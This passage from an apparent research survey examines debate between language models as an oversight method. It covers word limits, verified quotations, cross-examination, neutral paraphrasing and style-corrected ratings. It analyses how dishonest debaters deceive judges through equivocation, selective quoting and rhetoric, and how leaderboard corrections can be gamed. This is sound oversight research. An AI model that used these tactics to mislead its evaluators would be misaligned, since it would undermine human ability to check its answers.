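Khan and colleagues introduced the word limit after early tests in which models revised their arguments in response to criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer. To separate the effect of length from that of revision, the researchers ran a tournament between debaters writing 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and it favoured the longer arguments. They then asked for 100 words and discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150, since models often miss a word target. The bias towards longer arguments has weakened or reversed in some 2026 judges, but the limit also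 kept the comparison between debate and consultancy fair.

### Persuasive debaters under restrictions

The best-known finding concerns what happens when debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several arguments, up to 32, and let another model, which had not read the story either, pick the one most likely to win. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which debater 1 is expected to beat debater 2 with probability

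$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their ratings. A rating needs only the judge's verdicts, so developers could use it on questions nobody can answer.

Each debater also got separate ratings for arguing for correct and wrong answers. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. But selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for wrong answers, so judges became less accurate.

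This is the strongest evidence that rewarding debaters for winning can favour the truth, but it comes from debates with a word cap and checked quotations. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotes, and longer ones. In this format, persuading the judge depended partly on finding real evidence, which is easier for the side with the correct answer. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same from debaters who can say anything at any length. Khan and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, writing that without verified evidence a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

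Picking the best of 16 or 32 arguments is also mild optimization pressure compared with training. Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments kept a word limit too.

An ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system to see what it contributed, supports restriction more directly. Khan and colleagues compared debaters who could submit only quotes, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, judges did worst with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They did best with quotes alone, much better than with quotes and arguments together. Adding arguments to the same quotes therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments because they make the format more natural for human readers. The judge and debaters were all versions of GPT-4-Turbo, so the test does not show that people would also do best with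 quotes alone.

The benefit also depended on the judge's lack of information. When Khan and colleagues gave the debaters and the judge the same knowledge, debate did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten sets of general questions. Debate between GPT-4 models also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on questions with no hidden text. A verified quote is most useful to a judge who cannot read the source. Debates about mathematics or physics would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps a calculation or experimental data.

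### What a verified quote leaves open

An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they bear on the question or that the next paragraph doesn't contradict them. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant quoted passages that fitted its answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, got none, and could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. They were in the position of Milgrom's buyer, except that they didn't know what the seller could have shown.

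In a debate, the honest side can supply the missing passage if it finds it. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly, either missing a decisive passage or repeating earlier quotes. Some answers were also hard to prove with quotes, which puts honest debaters at a disadvantage in this format.

Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotes, although they were instructed not to. If a program deleted these quotes instead of labelling them, judges would not need to follow that instruction.

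A 2026 experiment suggests that a small amount of checking can be worse than none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older mid-sized model, debated questions about invented continents. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent. The judge did not, but could ask another model a fixed number of questions about whether the description supported a claim. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

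| Questions allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. Some of the smaller differences for the 8B judge could be due to chance, but the larger judge's rise from 1.9% to about 9% is less likely to be.

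Judges got some debates right without questions but wrong with them, for two reasons. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checking model rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention disputes, and the checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

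We can infer little about quotation from the checking model's mistakes, since a program that matches text cannot misread a question. Judges could easily trust verified quotes too much, because a dishonest debater can fill its turn with genuine quotations that prove nothing. Checking every quote automatically, as Khan and colleagues did, at least means the judge does not have to choose which few claims to check, and the 20-question result is slight evidence that thorough checking helps.

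### Short claims without a source to quote

Many debates have no text to quote. In 2019, OpenAI ran debates between people on physics questions, such as the one about the ice cube. These questions depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand, and a quotation would not settle them. Barnes and colleagues therefore restricted the arguments themselves, after unrestricted ones had failed.

The researchers' first debates were free text. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers read the transcripts and chose a winner. The researchers suspected that these judges were rushing, so they replaced them with capable, motivated people who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The researchers then set a stricter target, that judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the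 time while taking at most ten minutes to read and decide.

The main problem was that honest debaters couldn't get clear answers from dishonest ones. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and debaters tended to repeat their most compelling point in new words. A dishonest debater could also win by setting the terms of the discussion, breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. A rule against emotive words or jargon would not have prevented any of this.

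Under the new rules, both debaters simultaneously put forward an argument of two to four claims in each round, in up to 250 characters, including the point they were defending. Each then raised objections to the other's argument, again in up to 250 characters, and the other side had to concede or challenge each one. One of the challenged objections became the whole topic of the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no challenged objections remained, the judge decided the last dispute, and whoever won it won the debate.

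This is recursion, which Barnes and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked to break this down, the debater claims there are five up to 10, when there are four. Since there are three up to 5, there would have to be two more between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to check that range instead of counting all the primes up to 20. The only prime there is 7, unless "between" includes 5, which the debater has already counted.

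The word "between" shows the problem the rules created. Debaters cannot define unfamiliar concepts precisely in 250 characters, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness. As with "displaces" in the iceberg argument, a claim can have one reading that is true but doesn't support the conclusion and another that supports the conclusion but is false, and the debater adopts whichever reading the current attack doesn't refute. The judge cannot decide the debate by ruling against whoever is ambiguous, because at this length the honest debater is ambiguous too. A shorter limit therefore leaves less room for rhetoric but makes equivocation easier.

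Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater may put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after the opponent made the disputed claim. The copy has not seen what came later, so it cannot shape its answer to suit the current attack. The questioner may ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge one of the answers. If the answers are consistent, the dishonest debater has committed to one reading, and the honest debater attacks whichever step that reading makes false. If they vary, the honest debater can show the inconsistency. The judge reads none of the questioning unless a debater quotes it, so it takes up little of the judge's attention.

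A language model can easily be copied at an earlier point in a conversation for cross-examination. Human debaters need substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier round, or working in pairs with one partner out of the room. In the idealised setting of complexity theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows proofs exponentially longer than the question. Making debaters in the digit game name their digit in advance helped for a related reason, because a lying debater that cannot change its story has to defend one lie throughout. Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they had tested it mostly among themselves and had not yet tried to break it with outside debaters.

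They had also found a problem that cross-examination does not solve. The rules treat an argument as correct if the opponent cannot show where it goes wrong, so a dishonest debater can offer one too large or confusing for either side to check. Beth Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that the dishonest argument was wrong, because it implied that one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the argument used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she could not say which step failed, even though each claim fitted within the limit and was clear enough to challenge.

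## The case for rewriting arguments in a neutral style

Word limits also hurt honest debaters. Under the caps that Kenton and colleagues imposed, critics could no longer explain themselves with enough nuance, even where a fuller explanation might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues asked for ways to balance the game that restrict critics less, and style normalization is a candidate.

Judges also rarely notice when rhetoric is influencing them. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, only 30% of judges could tell which side had the manipulated speeches, and 11% could name the tactic. Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the manipulation may therefore help judges resist it, but most don't spot it. Rewriting removes the tactic either way. It could also protect honest debaters from judges who penalize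 rhetoric, such as the 2026 models that marked down correct answers written in an emotional tone.

### The procedure

Each debater writes its argument without restriction. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters to use logical reasoning and "persuasive rhetoric", and reminded them that winning was the main objective. The paraphraser sees the question and one argument at a time, and rewrites the argument in a house style, which might require short declarative sentences, no formatting, no intensifiers and one fixed word for each concept. The instructions are the same for both sides, and the paraphraser doesn't know which side is honest. A person or a second model compares the rewrite with the original and sends it back if the meaning has changed. The judge reads only the rewrites.

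The opponent should probably reply to the rewrite as well, or the judge will read objections to phrases that are no longer there. Developers would still have to run each debate in both speaking orders. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

The paraphraser should change an argument's surface but preserve its facts and logic, like the transformations with which *Inside the Unfair Judge* measures bias. As a simplification, suppose the judge's score for argument $a$ is $q(a)+z(a)$, where $q$ is the credit for content and $z$ the credit for presentation. The judge prefers $a$ to $b$ when

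$$[q(a)-q(b)]+[z(a)-z(b)]>0.$$

If the house style is uniform, it adds the same amount to both scores after rewriting and cancels out. But the rewriting may also alter the arguments themselves. If $d$ is the resulting change in credit for content, the judge now prefers $a$ when

$$[q(a)-q(b)]+[d(a)-d(b)]>0.$$

Neutral rewriting helps when it introduces less bias toward one side than it removes. The paraphraser may make mistakes, as long as they affect both sides about equally. This assumes that a neutral style exists, which some dispute.

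### The ice cube arguments, rewritten

A paraphraser that extracts claims might turn the two ice cube arguments into this:

| Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|
| The level stays the same. | The level rises. |
| A floating object displaces its own weight of water. | The trapped air holds the cube high in the water. |
| The ice weighs the same after it melts. | As the cube melts, the air escapes and the remaining ice settles deeper. |
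| The meltwater therefore fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. | Ice that sits deeper displaces more water. |
| The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing and leaves the water. | |

The neutral rewrite cuts the dishonest argument to its 33 words of content but shortens the honest one only from 50 words to 48. The false step remains, and it now has the same sober tone as the true ones.

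The honest argument has also lost precision. The honest debater wrote that the meltwater "exactly" fills the space, and the word matters because the level could move if the meltwater only roughly filled the space. A paraphraser that cuts intensifiers would still cut it. The honest debater had also written "pushes aside", avoiding "displaces", the word that the dishonest argument depends on. The rule of one word per concept changed "pushes aside" to "displaces". The two sides now use the same word in different senses, and a judge could take the honest debater's statement of the principle as support for the dishonest debater's last step.

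The dishonest argument ended with the claim that anyone who recites the rule for a solid cube has missed the bubble. This insult also implies that the rule doesn't apply to this cube. The paraphraser dropped both the insult and the implied claim, so the honest debater has one fewer false claim to attack.

### Design choices

Rewriting sentence by sentence would make lost content easier to catch, because each new sentence can be compared with its original. But it keeps the padding and repetition, so a point made four times still appears four times. Extracting claims removes the repetition but lets the paraphraser decide what counts as a claim.

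*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) used a stricter template to build test material for judges. The paper prompted a model to rewrite two answers in the style of a third text, mark the essential part of each, and make everything else identical. This is possible when the essential part is a word or two, such as whether a sum is correct. In a debate almost everything is essential, so little beyond the opening line could be made identical.

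Arguments could also be rewritten in formal logic. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably models reason, starts from a logical formula, transforms it by laws that preserve its meaning, and only then writes it out in English. The meaning can change only in that last step. Debaters write in English, so a paraphraser would first have to translate their arguments into formulas, and the meaning could change there too. In the ice cube example, it would need one symbol for the space taken up by the ice and its air together and another for the space taken up by the ice alone. The equivocation could no longer rest on a single word, but the paraphraser would have to choose which meaning the dishonest debater intended.

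The debater could make that choice instead. If each side must approve its own rewrite before the judge sees it, neither can later claim that the paraphraser misread its argument. An honest debater would ask for "exactly" to be restored. The opponent could also object, since it has a motive to catch a rewrite that improves the other side's argument. A sensible restriction would let debaters point to a missing or changed claim but not supply the new wording, since they could use it to bring the rhetoric back.

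Equalizing length is hard to do without losing substance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length, or cutting both answers to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. In the ice cube example, the limit would be 39 words, which would cut off the honest argument three words into its last sentence, before it explained why the bubble doesn't matter. A paraphraser with a word limit could choose better what to cut, but it would then be deciding which of the honest debater's reasons the judge reads.

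### Experiments that rewrite before judging

In the closest published experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, studied model judges that favour their own answers. They paired up models, had each judge both answers, and compared how often it picked its own with how often a panel of other models picked it. The difference is the judge's bias. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and measured the bias again. They highlighted these results:

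| Judge | Shared style | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A shared style removed about 30% to 60% of the bias. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges may also prefer the content of their own answers, which rewriting is not meant to change. The judges are old and mostly weak by 2026 standards, and neither style is neutral. The check that rewriting preserved content was also coarse. Chen and colleagues converted one model's answers into numerical representations before and after rewriting and found that the two sets largely overlapped. This check could miss a small change in meaning, such as the loss of the word "exactly" from an argument.

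In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) had every answer rewritten before a model scored it. This removed most of the advantage that styled answers had gained, but it also lowered the scores of ordinary answers by up to 0.64 points on a nine-point scale.

A lower score doesn't change the verdict of a debate if both sides lose the same amount. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models (models that learn to predict people's ratings), checks whether a transformation changes the ranking of two answers. Putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning, but a judge could reasonably mark it down for style. The loss matters if it comes from missing content, because some arguments would then lose more than others.

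Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ran into the same problem when they measured how much one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment, affects a reward model. The obvious method is to rewrite a cheerful answer in a neutral tone and compare the two scores. But the rewriting changes other things too, so the difference mixes the effect of cheerfulness with the effect of being rewritten. Their solution was to rewrite twice. The neutral version is rewritten as a cheerful one, and the comparison is between the two rewrites:

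$$R(\text{cheerful}(\text{neutral}(x)))-R(\text{neutral}(x)),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so its habits largely cancel. A debate paraphraser should likewise rewrite both sides, even when one argument is already plain.

The paraphraser will have its own style, and a judge from the same model family may favor it. This does no harm as long as both rewritten arguments have that style to the same degree. Developers could test for this by adapting a check from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which trained simple classifiers to separate good answers from bad ones using style alone. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used measures such as sentence length and punctuation. If a similar classifier could identify the dishonest side after rewriting, the two arguments would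 still differ in style.

### Meaning drift

A paraphrase can keep the topic and tone of an argument and still break it. *LGMT* gives the example of inferring "I own a car" from "My car has four wheels". If a paraphraser replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress text, lists seven things to check: the main topic, the entities named, the exact predicates, the links between statements, what pronouns refer to, who does what to whom, and the scope of qualifiers. In its example of a scope error, the original text says that the dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin, and the reconstruction says that Thorin is funny, except for the dwarves.

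Estimates of how often paraphrasing changes meaning depend on what the checker looks for. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 400 chatbot answers with as little overlap in wording as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 had kept their meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the 400 as possibly invalid. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings and checked only whether each rewrite expressed the same degree of certainty as the original. Certainty changed in an average of 50.6% of rewrites, ranging from 37.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 64% for Llama 3.3 70B.

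In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, a radiology report lists a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and the paraphrase attributes the feature to the disease. Across paraphrasing and rewriting as news, three of the five models raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. On whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims (15% to 25%), but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not validated that measurement against human readers.

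A paraphraser for debates has to delete "no room for doubt" and keep "probably", because "probably" is part of the claim. When rewriting scientific sentences, four of the five models made the least certain ones more certain in 50% to 75% of cases, and the most certain ones less certain in 20% to 50%. Rewriting of this kind would make cautious and bold debaters sound more alike, which is useful if the judge is swayed by confidence. But an honest debater who wrote "usually" may have to defend "always", which its opponent can refute with a single exception.

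Better instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the average fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. That balance matters most for training, where opposite errors can cancel out over thousands of debates. In a single debate, rewriting could still make one side sound more certain and the other less. Larger models were not consistently better. On radiology sentences, the largest model in each of three families still changed the certainty of roughly 19% to 27%.

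People checking rewrites would disagree about many of these changes. When 129 people compared pairs of texts for Belem and colleagues, their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated better with the group's average opinion than the typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). A panel or a validated model would therefore check rewrites better than one careful reader.

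The paraphraser may also correct a false statement in a bad argument. For example, it might replace "ice that sits deeper displaces more water", which is wrong, with "ice that sits deeper takes up more room below the surface", which is true of the ice alone. The argument still fails, but each sentence is now defensible. That could mislead a judge who checks one statement and then trusts the rest, as the smaller judge did in the debates about invented continents. None of these experiments measured how often models make such corrections when they rewrite arguments.

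### A paraphraser weaker than the debaters

Developers would trust the paraphraser because it is a person, or an older or smaller model with no stake in the verdict. Such a paraphraser will often understand less than the debaters do, but restating an argument is easier than judging it. Beth Barnes could presumably have reworded the argument about the two pipes, even though she could not find its flaw.

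It is less clear whether a paraphraser would favour the arguments that persuade it. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between whether their models supported or opposed a scientific claim and how the models shifted its certainty. This is mildly reassuring, but the sentences reported research findings and were not written to win over the reader, as a trained debater's would be.

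A stronger paraphraser might not solve the problem. *When Less is More* found that larger models kept the gist of a text better but were less sensitive to fine relations like the one the ice cube argument depends on. Models also seem to pull texts towards a common point. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and models revised essays. People shifted the meaning a little, in various directions, while models shifted it further and mostly in the same direction. The measure was again a numerical representation of the text, which may capture some style as well as meaning.

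### Training debaters behind a paraphraser

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a judge that reads only rewritten arguments. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge read the debaters' own words, so predictions about the effect of adding a paraphraser rest on reasoning rather than experiment.

If developers reward debaters according to the verdict after rewriting, the judge reads the same 33 words with or without the life jacket, so training would not encourage it. If they reward the verdict on the original text and add the paraphraser only later, the debaters will have learned rhetoric that the judge no longer sees. Rewarding the verdict after rewriting therefore seems better, but it also rewards any wording that the paraphraser happens to improve, and debaters may learn to produce such wording.

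Varying the rewrites would remove some of these errors. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts on each exchange. A developer could give each verdict a fresh paraphrase, so that an accidental change would affect only one verdict. This would multiply the computation needed for rewriting and would not fix errors that the paraphraser makes every time. Using one fixed rewrite would take less computation but might be less accurate. When Belem and colleagues made the models always choose their most likely next word, which makes the output nearly repeatable, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty.

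## The case for correcting scores for style and length

Style control leaves the text alone and corrects the scores afterwards, so there is no risk of a paraphraser dropping a word like "exactly" before the judge sees it. The correction takes little compute, and anyone who kept the verdicts can repeat it when they suspect that a new feature is influencing the judge. It also works whether the judge favors long arguments or penalizes them, while a word cap only makes sense if the judge favors them. If a judge marks padding down, as the 2026 models did, the estimated effect of length is negative and the correction raises the longer argument's score.

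### The Bradley-Terry model

The correction builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. Each competitor has a strength $\beta$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Its inverse gives the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an even contest and positive for the favourite. A debater that beats another 64% of the time is ahead by $\ln(0.64/0.36)=0.575$ in log-odds. Khan and colleagues used the same curve for their Elo ratings, but in different units, so 0.575 is about 100 Elo points.

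Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Chess federations instead update ratings after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such running scores never settle on the true strengths, whereas a fit to all the games at once does, provided the strengths are fixed. Debaters' strengths change during training, so their ratings would need a new fit at each stage.

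The style version adds one term:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z).$$

Here $z$ is the style difference, such as how much longer A's text is than B's, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference moves the judge. Each further feature gets its own $z$ and $\gamma$. Suppose A wins 64% of its debates with B, which is a lead of 0.575 in log-odds, and A's usual style advantage contributes 0.35 of that. Without the style advantage, A's lead is $0.575-0.35=0.225$, and its win rate falls to $\sigma(0.225)$, or about 56%. On the Elo scale, its lead shrinks from 100 points to 39.

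The fit can separate style from strength only if style varies. If A beats B more often in the debates where A writes more, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. If A always writes more than B, their debates alone aren't enough to tell whether A wins by arguing better or by writing more, so the effect of length has to be estimated from other debaters.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The best-known use is on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, fitted the votes with four style features: length, headings, bold type and lists. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and took the difference as a share of the total,

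$$z=\frac{\text{len}_A-\text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A+\text{len}_B},$$

so that 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02 and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Length had the largest effect by far. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models whose high positions had puzzled users, fell below most of the leading models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

An unplanned test came in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the model's answers as expressive and full of emoji, and reports that users missed these traits in the public version. With style control switched on, the experimental model fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. LMArena, the company then running the site, published more than 2,000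 of the model's battles and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The unmodified Maverick later ranked below rivals that were months old, Neowin reported.

Style control lowered the model's rank without anyone having to know what Meta had done, but only to fifth place, well above the unmodified version. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a difference in quality between the two versions. Some of it is probably style that the correction missed, because its four features included neither emoji nor enthusiasm.

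That month the site tried adding emoji and tone to its correction. It counted the emoji in each answer and had a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the tone with one of five labels from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the new ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena, as the company now calls itself, also reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. The correction could detect this pattern because it treated each tone label separately, not as a point on a single scale from bad to good.

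In 2026 Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, according to its description of the data. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding terms like those for style as one reason for using Bradley-Terry. Arena keeps changing the terms. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the plain model by default, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes from a new source, some ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

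### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a model judge in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval gave each model 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of a baseline model, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score was its average probability of winning. Some developers could raise their scores just by making their models write more.

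For a model $m$ and a baseline $b$ answering instruction $x$, Dubois and colleagues fitted

$$P=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{\text{std}(\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' strengths, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the standard deviation puts length differences on a common scale, and tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction (not a style coefficient, as it was above), and the $\psi$ terms are how strongly that difficulty affects each model. To get the corrected score, they deleted the length term and averaged the resulting probabilities over the instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

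The correction was tested by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
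| | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The correction nearly eliminated the effect for Mixtral but left much of it for Claude 2.1, whose concise answers may have been worse. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval scores and Chatbot Arena ratings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also like long answers, so the closer agreement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored length more than people do. It doesn't show that the corrected scores reflect correctness. AlpacaEval's baseline and judge are now several generations old, and the benchmark matters in 2026 mainly for its method, which Li and colleagues cited as a precedent.

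Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the correction attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The altered set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the simplest version of the correction raised to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

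An honest model can get a bad estimate too. AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, which requires both long and short answers from each. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the benchmark doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting a model for longer or shorter answers when it has produced too few of either. Arena uses one coefficient for all models, which requires less variation from each but assumes that an extra hundred words help every model equally.

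### Confounding and mediation

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. The correction removes this indirect effect and keeps whatever else makes the model win.

Length may also go together with something valuable. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better. The reasoning is then a confounder, a common cause of the length and the win. Their data contain no measure of it, so the fit credits part of its effect to length. If quality rises by $\delta$ for each unit of extra length, the fit finds roughly

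$$\hat\gamma\approx\gamma+\delta$$

and subtracts both. In the 64% example, suppose that 0.20 of the 0.35 came from extra reasons that took extra words. The correction should then have removed only 0.15, leaving A with 60% instead of 56%.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how large such effects can be. Scale AI, a data company, ran its own leaderboard with corrections for length, formatting and loading time. In the raw votes, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The table gives some of the ranks (with ties) under different corrections.

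| Model | No correction | Length only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, so it treats loading time as part of presentation. But a model with extended thinking is slow because it reasons for longer, and the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on the harder prompts. Subtracting the effect of the wait may therefore also remove some of the benefit of the reasoning. Scale AI acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain these preferences.

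Randomized trials, which Li and colleagues hoped to run, would help. Debate organizers could assign each side a random word limit, but a debater with 300 words can also offer more reasons than one with 100, so the results would combine the value of extra reasons with the bias toward length. Pairs with the same content, like those Soumik used to test formatting, would give a cleaner estimate. If we ignore ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown is about 2.0 in log-odds and GPT-4o's is about 0.2. A developer could subtract these amounts without also subtracting the effects of whatever else accompanies markdown. Each judge would need its own coefficient because the two preferences differ so much, and a coefficient measured on chatbot answers might not hold for debates.

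### Adjusting debater ratings

Nobody appears to have published style-corrected ratings of AI debaters. The nearest relative is probably RedTeam Arena, a project for which Angelopoulos and colleagues extended Bradley-Terry to rate models, the phrases that players were trying to make them produce, and the players themselves, all in one fit. A version for debate could be

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z+\eta h+\omega o,$$

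where $P$ is the probability that A wins, $h$ is $+1$ if A defends the correct answer and $-1$ if B does, and $o$ is $+1$ if A speaks first and $-1$ if B does. Developers would need questions with known answers to fit $\eta$, which measures how much being right helps.

In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 63% when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If we treat the two sides as equally skilled and ignore other differences, $\eta+\omega=0.53$ and $\eta-\omega=-0.36$. Solving gives $\eta=0.08$ for being right and $\omega=0.45$ for speaking first, which on their own correspond to win rates of only 52% and 61% respectively. Order suits this kind of correction well because the organiser can assign it at random, whereas debaters choose their own length.

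With the $\eta$ term, a developer could also check whether corrected debate ratings predict judge accuracy better than the raw ones do. Chatbot leaderboards have no answer key, so their developers can only compare corrected votes with other votes. That is weak validation, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of model quality.

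Correcting for total word count would penalize debaters for supplying verified quotes as evidence, so the fit should count quoted words separately or leave them out.

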